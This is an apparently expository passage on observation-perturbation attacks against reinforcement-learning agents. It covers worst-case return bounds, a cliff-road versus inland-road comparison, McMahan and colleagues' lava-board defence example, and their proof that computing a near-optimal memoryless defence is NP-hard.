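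The reply also fails if the new attacker lies outside the full class, as an undetectable attacker that exceeds $\varepsilon$ does. If the attacker has a different aim, such as causing speeding, the bound on return still holds but doesn't limit the speeding. Limiting it requires a second worst-case calculation, with the amount of speeding as the attacker's reward.

Even a correct bound can lead to the wrong choice between two agents. In the earlier example, the cliff road is worth 6 without an attack and 0 under the strongest one, while the inland road is worth 4.8 without an attack and 4.5 under the strongest one, so the inland road is better in the worst case. But if every real attacker must change its perturbations slowly, and can lower the cliff road's value only to 5, the cliff road is better.

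McMahan and colleagues compute an example on their lava board in which the attacker can strike only in two regions. A victim that knows these regions takes a different route between them and earns the full return of 3, even under the strongest permitted attack. The original victim, which ignored the attacker, ended at −100. Knowing the attacker's limits let the victim defend itself without losing any return here, because another route was just as short.

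Such a defence can still be hard to compute. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal memoryless defence against observation attacks is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof uses the weakest possible attacker, which has only one permitted observation in each state and therefore makes no decisions. Several states may still look the same to the victim, which then has to solve a partially observable problem.
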